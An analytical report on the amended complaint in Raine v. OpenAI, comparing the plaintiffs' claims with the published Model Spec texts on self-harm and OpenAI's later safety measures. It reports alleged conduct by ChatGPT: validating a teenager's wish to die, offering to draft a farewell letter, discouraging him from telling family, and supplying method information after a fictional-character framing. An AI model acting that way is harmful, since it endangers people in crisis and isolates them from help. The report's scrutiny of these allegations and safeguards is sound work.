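# The October 2025 amended complaint in Raine v. OpenAI

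## The lawsuit and what the amendment changed

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful death and product liability lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, as case CGC-25-628528. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and twenty employees and investors whom the Raines cannot yet name. The family's law firm, Edelson PC, replaced the original filing with a *First Amended Complaint* on October 22, 2025. The new complaint shifts the focus of the case to an allegedly deliberate choice by OpenAI.

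Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late fall he was writing to it about his anxiety and about suicide. He died on April 11, 2025, and his parents found the conversations when they searched his devices. Their original *Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

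### What a Model Spec is

The amended complaint centers on OpenAI's Model Spec, first published as a draft on May 8, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the document describes how the company's models should behave in ChatGPT and in products that other developers build on them. The draft combined broad objectives, such as benefiting humanity, with firm rules and with default behaviors that a user or developer could often change. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version still lets developers and users override most of the guidelines, and it ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers, which rank above those of users.

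A language model learns from a very large body of text, and its developer then steers its behavior through further training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces several answers to a prompt, people judge them against written guidelines, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In May 2024, OpenAI intended the Model Spec as guidance for the researchers and trainers who do this work, and planned only to explore whether models could learn from the text directly. The document therefore affects a model's answers indirectly, and those answers may not follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, still call the document a "north star" toward which the company keeps adjusting its systems.

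The Raines' lawyers describe a tighter link, writing that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT when it changed the text. But GPT-4o, the model Adam used, came out on May 13, 2024, five days after the first Model Spec. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* noted that OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from earlier documentation. The text published on May 8 therefore probably had little effect on how OpenAI trained the release version of GPT-4o. Either OpenAI was already training its models to stay in conversations about self-harm, or GPT-4o acquired that behavior in later updates. The Raines will need OpenAI's training records to establish which happened and to connect the change to the answers Adam received in 2025.

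### The two complaints compared

The amendment does not change the defendants or the seven causes of action. The new material is in the facts the lawyers plead under each cause.

| Cause of action | The claim | What the October version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | ChatGPT's earlier refusal rule, as proof that a safer design existed |
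| Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of dangers it knew or could have known | OpenAI knew it had loosened its own guidance twice |
| Negligence, design defect | A reasonably careful company would have designed GPT-4o differently | Such a company would have kept the refusal rule or built in automatic shutdowns |
| Negligence, failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned users and parents | The warning should have covered the rule changes and the weakening of safeguards in long conversations |
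| Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair and deceptive | OpenAI and Altman have kept misleading the public since the suit began |
| Wrongful death | The parents' own losses | The rule changes made such deaths foreseeable |
| Survival action | Claims Adam could have brought had he lived | His death followed from deliberate decisions |

Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines bring the unfair competition claim against only the OpenAI companies, citing, among other laws, California's criminal ban on encouraging suicide and its licensing rules for psychotherapists. Their lawyers date the end of the refusal rule to February 2025 in the design defect claim, but to May 2024 elsewhere in the filing.

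Nearly all the new factual allegations are in 43 consecutive paragraphs. Some concern a blog post of August 26, 2025, the day the suit began, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The central ones describe the two revisions of the guidance on self-harm, in May 2024 and February 2025. The rest criticize OpenAI's conduct since the suit began, including its parental controls.

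The August complaint also criticized the Model Spec, but on different grounds. The Raines' lawyers argued that OpenAI wrote it in a rush and left it contradictory, so that ChatGPT had to refuse requests about self-harm while also assuming that users meant well. They described the Model Spec as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine." In the October version, they removed that clause and argued instead that OpenAI used the Model Spec to take protections away.

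The amended complaint keeps the older argument alongside the newer one, and the two fit together awkwardly. The Raines now plead both that haste forced OpenAI into contradictory rules and that it changed the rules strategically, to keep users talking. They treat OpenAI's statement about long conversations as an admission of a defect it had concealed, then a few pages later call that explanation a "distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule. Plaintiffs may plead alternatives, and a company can act both hastily and on purpose, but evidence that the guidance was muddled makes it a little harder to argue that OpenAI planned it.

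### From recklessness to intent

The plaintiffs claim in *News Alert* (2025), their press summary of the amended complaint, that the legal theory has moved "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct." Ostrovsky (2025) reported the same description from the family's lawyers in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* and noted that the change could raise the damages.

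The complaint itself changed less than the phrase suggests. The Raines added no claim for an intentional wrong such as battery or fraud. In August they had already pleaded that OpenAI acted with "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors, citing the state's punitive damages statute. In October they repeated those paragraphs and added a similar one to the survival action.

That statute, California's Civil Code section 3294, allows damages meant to punish a defendant, in addition to those that compensate the plaintiff. The plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. Malice covers conduct intended to injure someone, as well as "despicable conduct" with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. The Raines therefore do not have to prove that anyone at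 OpenAI wanted Adam to come to harm. As Ostrovsky put it, their lawyers have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them.

Because the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiffs must also show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified the wrongful act. This helps explain why Altman features so prominently in both complaints. The plaintiffs could also use his September 2025 interview with the television host Tucker Carlson. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), Altman named himself as the person to hold accountable for the choices in the Model Spec, because he or the board can overrule them. His power to overrule decisions does not prove that he approved the one at issue.

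The amendment gives the Raines better evidence of willfulness, because a revised rule records a dated decision, while a hurried test leaves little record of what anyone decided. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* argued that publishing a Model Spec reduces a developer's legal exposure, since much of the law depends on the developer's intent. The Raines are instead using the published text as evidence against OpenAI.

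But deliberately editing a rule doesn't by itself show conscious disregard of a danger. OpenAI could have dropped automatic refusals because it thought a sympathetic reply and a hotline number would help a person in crisis more than a flat "I can't answer that." That choice would be deliberate and perhaps negligent, but not malicious. The punitive claim therefore depends on what OpenAI's leaders knew about the risk when they approved each revision, and on their reasons. Edelson told Ostrovsky in an interview that OpenAI made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement."

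The statute sets no fixed sum for punitive damages if the Raines prove malice or oppression. These damages are meant to punish the wrongdoer and discourage similar conduct, according to the jury instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025). The Raines ask for them on the claims they bring in Adam's place, but not on the wrongful death claim, which compensates them for their own loss. The court can exclude evidence of OpenAI's finances until jurors have awarded actual damages and found oppression, fraud or malice, according to the Judicial Council of California's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017).

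### The evidence for knowledge and motive

The Raines allege that the motive was competition. They say Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14, and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13. Staff allegedly asked for more time for red teaming, which means probing a system for ways it could cause harm, and Altman personally overruled them. The Raines' lawyers cite press reports for their claim that months of planned safety evaluation shrank to one week. They add that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year.

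Some of the plaintiffs' supporting testimony concerns other dangers. They quote OpenAI's preparedness team as calling the testing "squeezed", but by their own description that team evaluates catastrophic risks. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had co-led a team working on the risk that AI might threaten humanity. This testimony can support the claim that OpenAI was in a hurry, but it does not show that anyone weighed the risk to suicidal users.

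In August 2025, OpenAI published test results for GPT-4o with its later model GPT-5. In the category of self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single harmful prompts but 73.5 percent in dialogues of several turns. The lawyers infer that before release OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated prompts, although it had built the model for long conversations. The figures are good evidence of a weakness, but they were published four months after Adam's death and do not establish that OpenAI knew of the weakness in 2024. The company's blog post of August 26 does not establish this either, because OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem without saying when.

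The Raines would close that gap if they could prove one new allegation, that after May 2024 OpenAI's internal reports showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental health crises. Their lawyers plead this "on information and belief", which means the Raines believe it to be true but do not know it first-hand. To prove it, they would have to obtain the reports through discovery.

OpenAI's moderation software estimates how likely a message is to contain self-harm or other sensitive content. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. By their account, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet no system ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

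How strongly the scores prove OpenAI's knowledge depends on where they came from. The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems recorded them in real time. But the same figures appear in the August complaint, which was filed before discovery could have begun, and OpenAI also offers its moderation software to outside developers, so someone could have produced the scores later from Adam's chat logs. Even scores recorded at the time would show only what a program registered, while the punitive damages statute concerns officers and managers. The complaint also alleges that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" a user in crisis, which is a claim about what OpenAI could have done rather than what it knew. The last image Adam uploaded, on the night he died, scored 0 percent for self-harm, which supports the argument that the product was defective but weakens the argument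 that OpenAI had notice at that moment.

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have intervened because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and lyrics, so OpenAI evidently knew how to build a hard refusal. They also allege that ChatGPT ends the conversation in such cases, but their own examples don't support this. In one, ChatGPT declines to make an image and then offers to help with something else. The copyright comparison is a fair argument that ChatGPT could have refused to give dangerous information, but a weaker argument that it could have cut off a user altogether.

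The most widely quoted number in the amended complaint is Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and then die by suicide. He worked it out aloud rather than taking it from company data. According to the Singju Post's transcript, he reasoned that 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide and about 10 percent of the world uses ChatGPT, so about 1,500 of them must be users, "assuming this is right." *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) compares the 15,000 with the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, which is roughly 13,800 a week. With that figure, Altman's method would give just under 1,400.

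The estimate assumes that people who die by suicide use ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, and it includes no information about what they typed. Altman was guessing when he went on to say that they "probably talked about it", and he was lamenting lives that ChatGPT had failed to save, not conceding that it had caused deaths. In the amended complaint, the lawyers join fragments of his answer into one quotation and leave out his caveat. *News Alert* lists the estimate among the warning signs of May 2024 to February 2025, but Altman gave the interview two weeks after the Raines sued, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew when it revised its guidance.

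## What the guidance said and what the complaint says it said

The intentional misconduct theory depends on the claim that OpenAI once had a firm rule against conversations about suicide and then weakened it twice. OpenAI published all three texts at issue, so readers can check the claim against their wording. The Raines' lawyers tend to conflate users asking for harmful material with users confiding that they are thinking about suicide.

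| Text | A user asks for self-harm material | A user confides suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines | Refuse, with a line such as "I can't answer that" | No instruction in the passage the lawyers quote |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" (a rule that users and developers cannot override) | Listen, offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" (a default they can override) |
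| Model Spec, February 2025 | The same sentence (platform level: only OpenAI can change it) | Similar advice at greater length, and "never change or quit the conversation" (user level: a user or developer can override it) |

### The 2022 guidelines

The *First Amended Complaint* describes a "categorical prohibition" that lasted from July 2022 to May 2024. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide, even when a user only expressed suicidal thoughts, and each refusal was a "hard stop."

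The passage they reproduce is narrower. It covers what to do when a user requests "inappropriate content", and it lists seven kinds, from hate speech to malware. It defines self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders. A request for a story glorifying suicide clearly falls under that definition. A request for methods probably does too, although the definition doesn't mention instructions. But a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless has not requested such content. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) also described the line as covering requests for inappropriate content.

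The word in the guidance that best supports the complaint's reading is "depicts", which could cover a frank description of a suicide attempt. Even so, that wording limits what ChatGPT may write and does not instruct it to turn away a person who confides in it.

Like the Model Spec, these guidelines affected ChatGPT only indirectly, through human reviewers' ratings. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the process to training a dog rather than to ordinary programming, and acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes failed to refuse when it should have. "Hard stop" therefore overstates what the guidelines could achieve.

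OpenAI also released only "a portion" of the guidelines, the part on political and controversial topics. Its reviewers may have had separate instructions for users in distress. Kopytoff reported that OpenAI had already updated the guidelines in December 2022, and the lawyers cite no later version showing that the refusal line remained until May 2024. The full guidelines could settle whether there was a reversal. If OpenAI had told reviewers to turn away people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, the Raines are right about the first change. If it had already told them to respond with support, the May 2024 text mostly made existing practice public.

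### The Model Spec of May 8, 2024

The lawyers argue that OpenAI replaced refusal with an order to keep talking. In *News Alert*, they call staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm a "secondary" one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) ranks the two the other way round. The ban is one of the Rules, which OpenAI reserved for high-stakes situations, while the instruction not to quit the conversation is only a Default. The ban appears under "information hazards", next to the ban on helping with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In the example below it, a user asks about suicide methods, and the assistant declines to answer, then offers support.

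The lawyers quote the default in full but omit the next sentence, which refers back to the rule against enabling self-harm. They acknowledge the ban elsewhere in the complaint. In their older argument about haste, they even write that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that OpenAI had abandoned refusal.

The amended complaint conflates the 2024 and February 2025 versions of OpenAI's guidance. It says the hurried 2024 text forbade ChatGPT to ask users to clarify their intent. The 2024 section on assuming good intentions has no such ban, and the next section recommends clarifying questions when a request is unclear. OpenAI's instruction never to question users' intent in order to decide whether to refuse is in the February 2025 version, in a passage about illicit behavior.

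The May 2024 text does tell the model to stay in the conversation when a user confides suicidal thoughts. In one example, a user says they might kill themselves, and the approved reply offers sympathy, suggests talking to someone they trust, and gives emergency and hotline contacts. OpenAI marked three other replies as wrong. One changes the subject because the assistant feels uncomfortable, another offers cheerful generalities, and the third begins "I am not a therapist" and refers the user to a professional and a hotline. OpenAI was trying to stop the model from brushing people off, but it didn't say when the model should end the conversation.

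OpenAI had "not yet used" the document in that form, so its publication date is also weak evidence of when the company adopted the instruction to stay, or who approved it.

### The Model Spec of February 12, 2025

The lawyers say OpenAI then removed suicide and self-harm from "disallowed content" and left only an instruction to be careful. They add in *News Alert* that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban on encouraging self-harm, and that ChatGPT could help as long as death was not "imminent."

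OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not name self-harm in its list of disallowed content. The list was new, so OpenAI did not delete self-harm from an earlier version of it. OpenAI put information hazards on the list and moved the self-harm ban to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations." That section keeps the same sentence, that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", at platform level. The example is again a question about methods, which the assistant declines to answer, this time with a longer and warmer reply. Ostrovsky pointed out in October 2025 that the ban had survived. The complaint also quotes the ban, but describes it as a safeguard OpenAI knew to be ineffective.

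The new heading did not imply leniency, since OpenAI also placed the ban on helping with crimes under it, with the example of refusing to help build a bomb. The disallowed content list included erotica and gore, even though OpenAI permitted them in suitable contexts. When it announced the revision, OpenAI said the larger chapter containing both sections covered every reason for its models to refuse. The rule on information hazards stayed on the disallowed content list and now banned detailed steps for activities that "could harm people," which on a plain reading includes instructions for self-harm.

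The text gives the lawyers some support. In its overview, OpenAI distinguished requests that require "refusal" from those that require "extra caution", and the heading over the self-harm rule is closer to the second. OpenAI also ruled out exceptions for context, such as a historical question, when users ask for restricted content like information hazards, but the self-harm rule has no such sentence. The omission matters because the Raines allege that ChatGPT resisted one of Adam's questions about methods, then answered it once he said he was creating a fictional character. The May 2024 rule also lacked that sentence, so OpenAI did not remove a protection here, though it missed a chance to strengthen the existing one.

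The argument about "imminent" harm wrongly combines two separate rules. OpenAI told the model to try to prevent imminent harm when it notices a dangerous situation, such as a gas leak or unsteady scaffolding. The ban on enabling self-harm is not limited to imminent harm, and nothing in the text allowed ChatGPT to help with a suicide planned for a later date. The self-harm rule uses "imminent" only in an instruction to always recommend immediate help when the user is in imminent danger.

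The Raines argue that a reasonable system would have alerted the authorities about Adam, but OpenAI's published guidance discouraged such action. In one example under the imminent harm rule, a user reports a stranger outside their home, and OpenAI marks as "overstepping" a reply in which the assistant says it is contacting the police.

The clearest change in the plaintiffs' favor is that OpenAI replaced "should not change or quit the conversation" with "should never." OpenAI gave the instruction only user-level authority, so under the written rules the platform-level ban overrides it whenever the two conflict. Still, the new wording is more absolute, and OpenAI again included no exception for a conversation that was going badly.

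The complaint says the expanded passage gave ChatGPT a three-step script: acknowledge the emotion, reassure, continue. It links this script to replies in which ChatGPT allegedly validated Adam's wish to die and offered to help him write a farewell letter. The first and last steps summarize the text fairly, but the complaint misreads "reassure", because OpenAI's examples of reassurance praise the user for reaching out, and the same passage tells the model to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior." If ChatGPT wrote what the Raines allege, it broke the February guidance. That would support a claim that OpenAI sold a product that did not follow the company's own safety rules, rather than a claim that the rules told ChatGPT to behave this way.

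OpenAI had warned in the document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. It reported that models in early tests followed the text much better than its best system of May 2024 had, but still had "significant room for growth."

### What the usage figures show

The lawyers connect the February revision to Adam's death by pointing to his use of ChatGPT. *News Alert* reports that he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, with 1.6 percent containing self-harm language. The figures rise to 200 a day and 11 percent in March, then 300 a day and 17 percent in April.

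It is unclear what these numbers count. The lawyers write of 300 "chats" a day in one place and over 300 messages "in a single day" in another. The second wording suggests a peak rather than an average. Elsewhere they say Adam and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day, perhaps counting both sides. They also say self-harm language increased tenfold, which is true of the percentage, but the number of such messages would have grown far more because the total was also rising.

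The figures are also hard to reconcile with the moderation data in the same complaint. If Adam's typical day in April had 300 messages, 17 percent would be about 51 a day, or more than 500 that month before he died on April 11. But OpenAI's software allegedly flagged only 377 messages for self-harm over the whole period. The 17 percent may come from a keyword count that includes ChatGPT's own messages, which by the lawyers' tally mentioned suicide 1,275 times, compared with 213 times in Adam's. The rise may well be real, but its size depends on a method the lawyers have not explained.

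Even exact figures would not show that the revision caused the rise. The complaint gives no number for February, so it is unclear whether use jumped after the change on February 12 or was already climbing. Its own account suggests that use was already climbing. It dates Adam's disclosure of suicidal thoughts to late 2024 and says ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January, when the May 2024 text was still current. A worsening crisis could have led him to write more often and more darkly, and ChatGPT's replies could have deepened that crisis regardless of the new wording.

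Besides the training records, data on other users would help. If their conversations about self-harm did not also grow longer after the change, the rise in Adam's use probably had another cause.

### Refusing or staying in the conversation

Edelson made a better argument for the Raines when he told Ostrovsky that the rules were contradictory, since they required ChatGPT to keep the conversation going and also not to enable self-harm. This argument does not depend on the claim that OpenAI dropped its ban. But the two rules are logically compatible, because the assistant can decline to discuss methods and still listen, as it does in OpenAI's own example.

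The duty to stay in the conversation is hard to carry out because a person in crisis may ask again, rephrase the question, or offer an innocent reason for it, and the assistant has to refuse safely every time. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so the duty keeps a vulnerable user talking when refusals are least reliable. According to the February 2025 text, ChatGPT may also drop part of a very long conversation because the model cannot process it all, and that part could include an early disclosure of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI nevertheless wrote "never" and set no limit, such as ending the exchange after repeated requests for methods.

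This argument doesn't explain everything the Raines allege. Their lawyers say ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, and neither a long conversation nor a duty to keep talking would explain that.

The case for continuing the conversation is that a flat refusal can feel like rejection. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, perhaps for the first time, may conclude that the subject is shameful and tell nobody else. A supportive reply can at least direct them to a person who can help, which "I can't answer that" does not do.

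In a September 2025 open letter, clinicians proposed a response between the two. The complaint quotes them as wanting ChatGPT to answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, then directing the user to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line. The Raines' lawyers cite the letter to support a bright-line rule, but the proposed message offers much more help than the 2022 refusal. It is also close to the "I am not a therapist" reply that OpenAI had marked as wrong in May 2024. The Raines would have a stronger argument if they said that OpenAI's guidance discouraged a response that some clinicians later recommended.

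Research from 2025 raises doubts about whether chatbots were ready for the longer role. Fortune (2025) reported that a RAND Corporation study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about suicide found a need for "further refinement" in all three. According to Information Age, OpenAI said its later model GPT-5 gave at least 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, which would still leave up to three quarters of those responses. OpenAI has since described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, where a duty to stay in the conversation is riskiest.

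Neither the letter nor the RAND study compares how people fare after a chatbot refuses them with how they fare when it keeps talking, so the evidence doesn't show that the 2022 approach was safer, even on the Raines' broad reading of it. It is stronger evidence against the word "never," since a short, warm reply and a referral to human help would meet the clinical objection to refusal without requiring months of conversation.

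OpenAI has said little in public about why it chose its wording. In *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, Harrison Dupré reported asking the company why it had changed the guidance and whether it had consulted mental health experts. A spokesperson replied with condolences and a list of current safeguards, including hotline referrals and parental controls, but answered neither question. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively. It did not mention the Model Spec.

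## OpenAI's safety measures after the suit and the criticism of them

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT repeatedly since the Raines sued. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers devote 16 paragraphs to OpenAI's conduct up to October 2025 and dismiss its new measures as "cosmetic." They mainly object that OpenAI has not restored a rule barring ChatGPT from conversations about self-harm, and they call every other measure "downstream" of that choice. Some of their narrower criticisms are stronger than this main objection, and independent testers have since reached similar conclusions.

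### The statement on long conversations

In its August 26, 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI did not explain the cause, but the way language models work suggests two possibilities. A model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of intimate or permissive messages, that history may influence the next reply more than the safety training does. In a very long chat, the model may also no longer have access to the early messages. Warning signs from earlier chats can also be missing when a user starts a new one, and OpenAI said it was still researching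 how to keep its safeguards working across conversations.

The post described a second weakness that does not depend on the length of the conversation. Separate software, called a classifier, checks ChatGPT's replies and blocks those that violate its safety training, but the classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity" of the content. This could help explain the failures in short exchanges that the Raines also allege.

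The plaintiffs treat OpenAI's August 26 post as an admission of a hidden defect and infer from it that the company knowingly kept an unsafe product on the market. They go too far in claiming that OpenAI acknowledged long conversations as the way people actually use ChatGPT, since the post describes short exchanges as the "common" ones. They also allege that OpenAI acknowledged no safety problems before the suit, but in an earlier post announcing break reminders, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency." That concession did not mention suicide or long conversations, so OpenAI still disclosed something new on August 26.

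Another statement in the August 26 post is a bigger problem for the amended complaint. OpenAI wrote that it had trained its models "since early 2023" to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, ChatGPT was already meant to comfort distressed users more than a year before May 2024, when the Raines say OpenAI abandoned refusal. The statement is self-serving, but OpenAI made it two months before the plaintiffs raised that theory.

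### Parental controls

OpenAI previewed parental controls on September 2 and released them on September 29. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. Linking automatically reduces the teenager's exposure to graphic content and to sexual or violent roleplay. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory, voice mode or image generation.

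The controls include an alert system. When software detects possible signs that a teenager is considering self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI also said it was working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent. A month earlier, it had said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement because it wanted to protect users' privacy.

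The Raines' lawyers write that the system does not "alert parents when a child discusses self-harm or suicide." This misdescribes what OpenAI had announced for linked accounts three weeks earlier, but it is accurate for teenagers without linked accounts. The lawyers are also right that the controls did not verify users' ages or require a parent's consent to open an account.

The plaintiffs cite a Washington Post investigation of October 2, 2025, as evidence that the controls fail. They say a reporter got around the controls "in a matter of minutes," but they do not describe the reporter's method or say whether the test covered the alerts as well as the settings. Experts interviewed by Consumer Reports said a teenager can easily get around the controls by opening a second account with another email address, using ChatGPT without logging in, or wording a request so that the model ignores its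 restrictions. OpenAI itself had warned that a determined user could bypass its guardrails.

Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that advises families on technology, published a more detailed assessment the day after the Raines amended their complaint. Its testers found that alerts about suicide or self-harm "frequently arrived over 24 hours later." They rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers but credited it with better crisis detection. OpenAI had consulted the group on the controls, and the group's head of AI programs had called them "a good starting point." Zhu tested the controls with a simulated teenager's account in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, an evaluation for the Family Online Safety Institute, and also found delayed enforcement and weak age checks.

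A day's delay could make an alert useless on the night of a crisis. The delay would have mattered less earlier in Adam's case, because OpenAI's software had allegedly begun flagging his messages months before he died. But his parents would have received an alert only if Adam had linked his account to theirs, and the Raines say he hid his distress from his family.

The plaintiffs also criticize OpenAI's new expert council on well-being, saying that none of its eight members specializes in suicide prevention. They do not mention the separate network of physicians that OpenAI described in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). More than 90 physicians in that network, including psychiatrists, had already advised on how the models should behave in mental health conversations.

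### Routing conversations to other models

In the same September 2 post, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT already had a router, a program that picks a model to suit the conversation. Signs of acute distress would now trigger a switch to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI began testing the new routing the weekend before it released the parental controls.

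The plaintiffs complained that GPT-4o was "still fully available to minors" in October 2025. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in August but had not withdrawn the older model. With routing, a distressed teenager who chose GPT-4o should get answers from a safer model, a change the lawyers do not address in their critique. But routing works only if the software detects the distress, which is harder when someone reveals it gradually or gives an innocent reason for a dangerous question. By May 2026 the default model was GPT-5.5 Instant.

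### Age prediction

OpenAI plans to address the problem of unlinked accounts by estimating users' ages. Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) noted that Altman announced the plan hours before a congressional hearing on the issue. OpenAI was still developing the system when the Raines amended their complaint. In December 2025 the company said it was in the early stages of introducing the system and would apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age.

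Age prediction partly answers the plaintiffs' objection that parental controls shift responsibility to parents, because it can protect teenagers whose families have never heard of the controls. But it doesn't provide the verified parental consent the Raines want, and parents still have to link accounts to receive alerts. The system can also misjudge users' ages. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI acknowledged these errors and was still expanding the teenage version's availability.

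### Altman's October 14 post and adult content

On October 14, 2025, eight days before the amended complaint, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said the restrictions had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax them "in most cases" because it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools.

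Altman said that within weeks, users would be able to choose a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, including one that acted like a friend. Users would get the friendlier personality only if they wanted it, he said, "not because we are usage-maxxing." He also said OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as it expanded its age checks.

In *News Alert*, the Raines' lawyers describe this as a plan to allow "erotic chatbots" without mentioning the restriction to verified adults, which would have excluded Adam, who was 16. The friendlier personality is more relevant to their case, because they blame GPT-4o's warmth for his dependence on it. They also deny that OpenAI had mitigated anything, and Altman's post gave no evidence that it had.

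Altman defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). But the company missed its December date. It delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

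Reports differ on why OpenAI delayed its NSFW chatbot plans. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first, which is close to the Raines' concern. TechSpot reported that the company was refocusing on other products. The delay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had come to share the plaintiffs' view of the danger.

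### Did the guidance change after Adam's death?

In *News Alert*, dated October 22, 2025, the lawyers claim that the guidelines in place when Adam died "remain unchanged today". The version of OpenAI's Model Spec dated April 11, 2025, the day he died, kept the February wording on self-harm. OpenAI published another version on October 27, five days after the amended complaint.

| Passage | April 11, 2025 | October 27, 2025 |
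|---|---|---|
| Ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm | Platform level | Same sentence, at a new "root" level that even OpenAI's system messages cannot override |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | No instruction in the self-harm rule | Respond with the same care when context "strongly suggests" a credible risk |
| Conversations about mental health | "never change or quit the conversation" (user level) | Same wording and level |
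| Users' human relationships | No separate section | The assistant may not undermine a user's desire for them (root level) |

The plaintiffs' claim about the self-harm text was probably correct when they made it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI presented attention to indirect signals as part of its latest update. The claim was out of date within a week, but the revision kept the sentence the plaintiffs object to most, the instruction never to quit.

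Two of the new examples resemble problems alleged in the complaint. In one, OpenAI tells the model to respond with concern when a user mentions losing a job and then asks where to buy an item that could be used for self-harm. In the other, a reply tells the user not to worry about other people because "I see you like they never could," and OpenAI marks it as a violation. The Raines allege that ChatGPT told Adam his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see."

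OpenAI said the revision only made "longstanding goals more explicit." That claim helps it deny that the earlier guidance was defective. But if discouraging isolation was already a goal in April, the replies the Raines describe fell short of OpenAI's own standard.

### Rules for teenagers

On December 18, 2025, OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be transparent about expectations. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

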